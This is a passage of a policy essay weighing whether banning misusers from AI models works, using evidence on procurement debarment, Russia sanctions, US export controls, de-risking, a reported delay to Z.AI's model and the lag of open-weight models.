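Szerman estimates that debarment cut a workplace's employment by 47.7 percent on average, but she calculated this with logarithms, which give great weight to workplaces whose staff drops to zero. Her other results suggest a fall closer to 30 percent, since debarment made a workplace 15.1 percentage points more likely to vanish from the records and the survivors shrank by about 16.5 percent. Some of the vanished workplaces may have stayed in business, because a move to a new tax number looks the same in the records as a closure.

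Studies of sanctions have produced conflicting results. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) studied US and EU sanctions on Russian targets from 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They matched the sanctions lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries. Relative to unsanctioned peers, a listed firm lost about a quarter of its revenue, more than half of its asset value and a third of its staff. In a later version of the paper, Ahn and Ludema (2019) add that losses were greater in sectors that depended on Western services.

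*Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (University of Florida, 2023) describes research that found only temporary damage from the same sanctions. Listed firms reorganised their subsidiaries, changed suppliers or turned to the state for help. Other researchers found that listed firms did better than their peers on average, because the Russian government subsidised them. Ahn and Ludema similarly found that firms Russia had classed as strategic before the sanctions largely escaped harm, at the government's expense.

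These studies share a weakness in comparing listed Russian firms with unlisted ones. The comparison understates the damage if the sanctions also hurt the unlisted firms, for example by making loans scarce, and overstates it if unlisted firms took over the listed ones' customers.

Ahn and Ludema found that subsidiaries in which a listed company held only a minority stake lost about as much as majority-owned ones, even though the sanctions left them free to trade. Banks and suppliers apparently avoided anything connected with a listed name. An owner who sells down to 45 percent to evade the 50 percent rule may therefore gain less than the rule suggests, at least if the owner's identity is widely known.

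The Entity List also seems to hurt listed firms badly. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and a difference-in-differences design that allows for firms joining the list at different times. Listing reduced a Chinese firm's revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so listed firms typically shrank but survived.

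The three researchers, who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, conclude that listed firms have few ways around the restrictions. Their data can't support that because, as they acknowledge, they could not see whether a listed firm had set up new related companies. If a listed chip designer moved its contracts to an unlisted sister firm, the listed firm's reported revenue would collapse even though the same people were still designing the same chips.

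In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) studied the export bans that 35 countries imposed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The banned goods had made up 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The researchers could see evasion because they had Russian customs records showing where goods came from as well as who shipped them.

Imports of banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 62 percent relative to other imports. Imports of the same goods from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150 percent. Almost all of this increase was goods rerouted through those countries from elsewhere, often from the sanctioning countries themselves. Even with rerouting, total imports of the banned goods fell by 27 percent, and firms that had relied on them lost 14 percent of their revenue.

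Imports of critical weapons components were an exception to the average. They did not fall at all, because friendly countries supplied more of them. Rerouting takes money and effort, and Russia evidently made the effort for the parts its army needed most. That is a bad sign for bans on model access, because an AI laboratory that wants answers from a rival's model is more like a buyer of missile parts than a buyer of ordinary machinery. It can also find an intermediary more easily, since model access involves no shipment for a customs officer to inspect.

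Egorov and colleagues studied country-wide bans on goods, so their results may not carry over exactly to a list of names. A list should be easier to evade, since a buyer needs only a new name, not a new country.

### Deterring others

Deterrence is hard to observe because nobody records the bribes that firms decide not to pay. *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, 2021) therefore tested it in a laboratory with 196 paid participants.

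In one experiment, groups of four bid for contracts. Two strong bidders had low costs and could agree to rig the auction, with one paying the other to submit a losing bid. Two weak bidders had high costs and could not join the agreement. In some sessions, the computer detected a bidding ring half of the time and excluded both members for the next three or six rounds. In others, it fined them 24 points, about what they lost from a three-round exclusion.

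| Penalty | Strong bidders who chose to collude | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 70.7 |
| Three-round debarment | 57.5% | 65.0 |
| Six-round debarment | 22.6% | 43.7 |
| Fine of 24 points | 48.4% | 50.9 |

Both debarments reduced collusion, and the longer one worked much better. The three-round debarment barely lowered the price the buyer paid. It deterred fewer people, so the strong bidders spent 27 percent of the rounds excluded, compared with 7 percent under the longer penalty. While they were away, the weak bidders faced less competition and charged more.

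Auriol and Søreide (2017) reached compatible conclusions from theory. In their model, debarment may deter corruption where competition is low, if firms value future public contracts and face a real risk of detection. Debarment makes little difference in highly competitive markets.

The laboratory result is limited because nobody in the experiment could come back under another name, and the detection rate was a generous 50 percent. If *p* is the chance of detection, *v* the value of access per day and *d* the number of days before the person regains access, the expected loss from misconduct is *p* × *v* × *d*. In the experiment, a strong bidder who was caught lost 8 points a round for three rounds, so with a 50 percent chance of detection the expected loss was 12 points.

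For a chatbot user who can open another account within an hour, *d* is close to zero, however long the ban lasts on paper. Extending the ban from one year to five would not deter this person. It might deter a company that would have to replace its name, bank account and contracts to return.

Sharing a debarment list can weaken deterrence, even though the offender then loses several markets at once. Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *Should I Share or Should I not?*. In the model, two public buyers repeatedly hire contractors, and one large firm can work for both. Each buyer can judge the quality of the work, though it sometimes mistakes good work for bad. It cannot prove bad work in court, so the only punishment is permanent debarment.

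Suppose one buyer judges good work correctly 99 percent of the time and another 90 percent, and a large firm works for both in every period. If the buyers keep separate exclusion lists, an honest firm would last 100 periods on average with the careful buyer. If they share a list, a mistake by either buyer excludes the firm from both, so it survives each period with a probability of 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 percent, and lasts about nine periods on average. Good work costs money, and the firm has less reason to spend it if it will soon be excluded anyway. The careful buyer may then get worse work than before it shared its list.

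This is theory, and the effect is weaker in practice because real debarments expire. But it implies a further harm from mistaken listings, which a shared list of banned AI users would spread. A security company that keeps good records and gives every employee a separate login does so partly to protect its access. If it can lose all its access through another provider's mistake anyway, it has less reason to take those precautions.

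### Harm to bystanders

Szerman also followed about 81,000 people who had worked for at least three years at a workplace that was later debarred. Their chance of having a formal job fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to similar workers elsewhere, and their earnings fell by 22 percent on her main measure. Managers, long-serving employees and the highly paid lost the most.

The average worker probably lost less than the estimated 22 percent. Szerman found no significant fall in earnings among people who still had formal earnings, and if only about one person in thirty lost a formal job, average pay should have fallen by closer to 3 or 4 percent. Here too, using logarithms gives great weight to anyone whose pay drops to zero. She reports that the finding holds under other definitions of earnings, though the size of the loss may depend on the definition. The records also miss informal work,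 which employed about 40 percent of Brazil's workers in 2017, so some people who appear to have earned nothing presumably had informal jobs.

Whatever the average loss, a few people lost a lot, and most of them had probably never bribed anyone. Szerman did not measure the benefits of debarment, so her results can't show whether the policy was worth it.

Punishing firms can also harm others that had no connection to the misconduct. *The Real Costs of Washing Away Corruption* finds that after Brazil's huge Lava Jato corruption investigation began in 2014, banks that had lent heavily to the firms under investigation cut their lending to other customers, who then reduced staff and wages. An investigation that large does more than exclude firms from contracts, so these effects are an upper bound for debarment alone.

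Banks and suppliers that fear penalties often drop every customer who resembles a listed party, a practice the financial industry calls de-risking. The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy said the most affected customers included small money-transfer businesses, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with little dollar business. It gave low profits as the main reason. The minority-owned subsidiaries in Ahn and Ludema's data seem to have been harmed by the same caution.

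Exporters behave similarly. A 2007 US rule required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were going to the Chinese military. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller American firms struggled to work out which Chinese companies had military ties, so many avoided any sale that might get them into trouble. Research by Crosignani and others, described by Albertson and colleagues, found that when the US government listed a Chinese company, its American suppliers stopped exporting to all Chinese customers, including unlisted ones. The Chinese firms found other suppliers, and the American firms lost profits and jobs.

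The work of clearing false matches can lead banks to refuse customers. Suppose a bank earns $60 a year from an account whose owner shares a name with someone on a sanctions list. If the software flags him three times a year and a $40-an-hour employee spends half an hour on each review, the reviews cost the bank the full $60. The bank then has a reason to close the account even though every review clears him. Customers refused for this reason would mostly be people whose names are common on the lists.

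Suppliers' caution harms lawful customers, but it also makes exclusion harder to evade. If suppliers dealt with everyone the law allowed, a listed firm could trade through an unlisted affiliate. When suppliers refuse all doubtful business, they turn away the affiliate and also an unrelated firm in the same city with a similar name.

### Which costs would recur with models

Security researchers are the most likely to be harmed by the same caution at AI companies. Their requests look like an attacker's, and a freelance tester with an ordinary subscription brings in too little money to justify repeated reviews. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 security users were abusers, refusing all 100,000 would turn away 999 honest people for every abuser. Programmes such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduce the problem for testers who can show a client's permission, but do less for students and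 hobbyists.

Exclusion would also deter honest users more than criminals. An honest researcher who loses access will probably appeal or stop, while a criminal will buy a stolen account. The owners of insecure software then lose someone who might have warned them and remain exposed to the criminal.

Exclusion by nationality would also recur. The complaints of Russian passport holders and the June 2026 order against foreign users suggest that it already has to some extent. Cautious companies screen by nationality because it is easy to record and because accepting a dangerous customer could be very expensive. If a law made providers liable for customers whom they "should have known" to be dangerous, they would probably respond as the exporters did in 2007.

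A ban from an AI model would also affect employees, but less severely. A ban on Larkfield's account could stop all sixty of its staff from using a tool they work with every day, but the firm would keep its contracts and could usually find another model. A company that sells a product built on one provider's model would suffer more, because a ban would also cut off its customers.

Debarring a contractor leaves the government with fewer bidders, which is why prices rose in the auction experiment. Banning a customer from an AI model would mostly avoid this problem because it doesn't reduce the number of companies selling models. The exception is a customer that also builds models, since banning it can protect the provider from a competitor.

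### The delay to Z.AI's model

The best evidence so far that AI companies' defences have slowed a determined misuser comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November in The Business Times. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter said the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. Only one gave a reason, attributing the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

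A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many of the arrangements through which Chinese companies use advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to the same person, Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The timing helps to separate the two causes. A rule that began on 19 November can't explain much of a delay that was already under way, unless Z.AI or its suppliers had acted in advance, but it could explain any slip into 2027. On this account, the defences delayed Z.AI by perhaps several weeks, and other causes that the source did not name contributed to that delay. Training a model of about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can run late for many reasons, and people close to a company may prefer to blame American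 restrictions rather than its own engineers.

The report also doesn't show that banning accounts caused any of the delay. American developers have other defences. For instance, many hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it makes especially good training material, as CNAS explains. A laboratory with thousands of working accounts would still get worse data without that reasoning.

CNAS says the ideal way to measure the effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. Without that experiment, every estimate is inferred from release dates, test scores and what people in the industry say.

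The delay may also matter less than it seems. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### What open-weight models leave for exclusion to achieve

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by six months to a year. The gap probably varies by task. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of practical programming than on tests of abstract reasoning, so a person who wants help writing malicious code may have a shorter wait than average for a comparable open model.

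A ban delays a misuser until he regains access or an open-weight model can do the same thing, whichever comes first. The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore sets an upper limit on the delay. If a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January and open-weight models catch up between July and the following January, banning a misuser in March can delay him by four to ten months at most. If he buys a resold account two weeks after the ban, the delay is two weeks.

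This limit can change. The Business Times reports that Moonshot AI, whose models have been among the leading open-weight ones, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release is equally far behind the frontier when it comes out, a one-year interval would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six, leaving anyone who relied on Moonshot alone about three months further behind. The gap would grow by less for users who can switch to other Chinese developers' models, which come out on different dates.

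How much the gap is worth depends on what the misuser wants to do. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Misuser | Needs the newest model? | What a ban can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of scam emails or fake posts | No | Inconvenience and a little extra cost |
| Intruder using known software flaws | Seldom | Some delay, mostly for unskilled intruders |
| Intruder looking for unknown flaws in well-defended systems | Often | Months, if the intruder can't get back in |
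| Person seeking help with a biological weapon | Until an open-weight model gives the same help | Delay until then, which may be very valuable |
| Laboratory distilling a rival's model | Yes | Delay after each new release, if the provider can find the accounts |

Scammers are probably the largest group, and excluding them achieves the least, because older models already write fluent emails in most languages. Banning them still makes sense for a provider that doesn't want to help them, but stopping scammers would be a weak reason to build a shared list, given its risks to honest users.

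Even Anthropic's small model could reproduce the exploit behind the June shutdown, so a provider that assumes only its best model is dangerous may overestimate how much intrusion a ban on that model prevents.

Laboratories that distill other developers' models need the newest ones almost by definition, because they want capabilities their own models lack. Exclusion could set these laboratories back more than anyone else in the table, but they are also the best at evading it.

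Delaying the others helps only if somebody uses the time. If defenders with vetted access find and fix the flaws in hospital software during the six months before an open-weight model can find them, the delay has protected patients. If nobody installs the fixes, the attack does the same damage half a year later. The case for delay is stronger in biology, because even a year without a capable assistant might keep someone from an attack that can't be undone. But defences such as vaccines usually take longer to prepare than software fixes.

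Exclusion can also push people to build substitutes. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese importers of the 59 product categories that the 2007 US rule controlled with importers of 18 categories that officials had removed from the draft. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent and total imports of those goods fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled.

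The comparison isn't perfect, because officials removed the 18 categories partly because they judged that China could get them elsewhere, which gave importers of those goods less reason to invent their own. Patents are also a rough measure of ability. Studies of the Entity List disagree about whether listed firms become more innovative.

Chinese AI companies have strong reasons to build their own models whether or not American providers serve them. But each group of customers that the providers exclude, from banned laboratories to Russian programmers who have done nothing wrong, becomes part of the market for open-weight models. If those customers' money and attention help the developers of these models catch up faster, a broad exclusion would shorten the delay that gives a ban most of its value.
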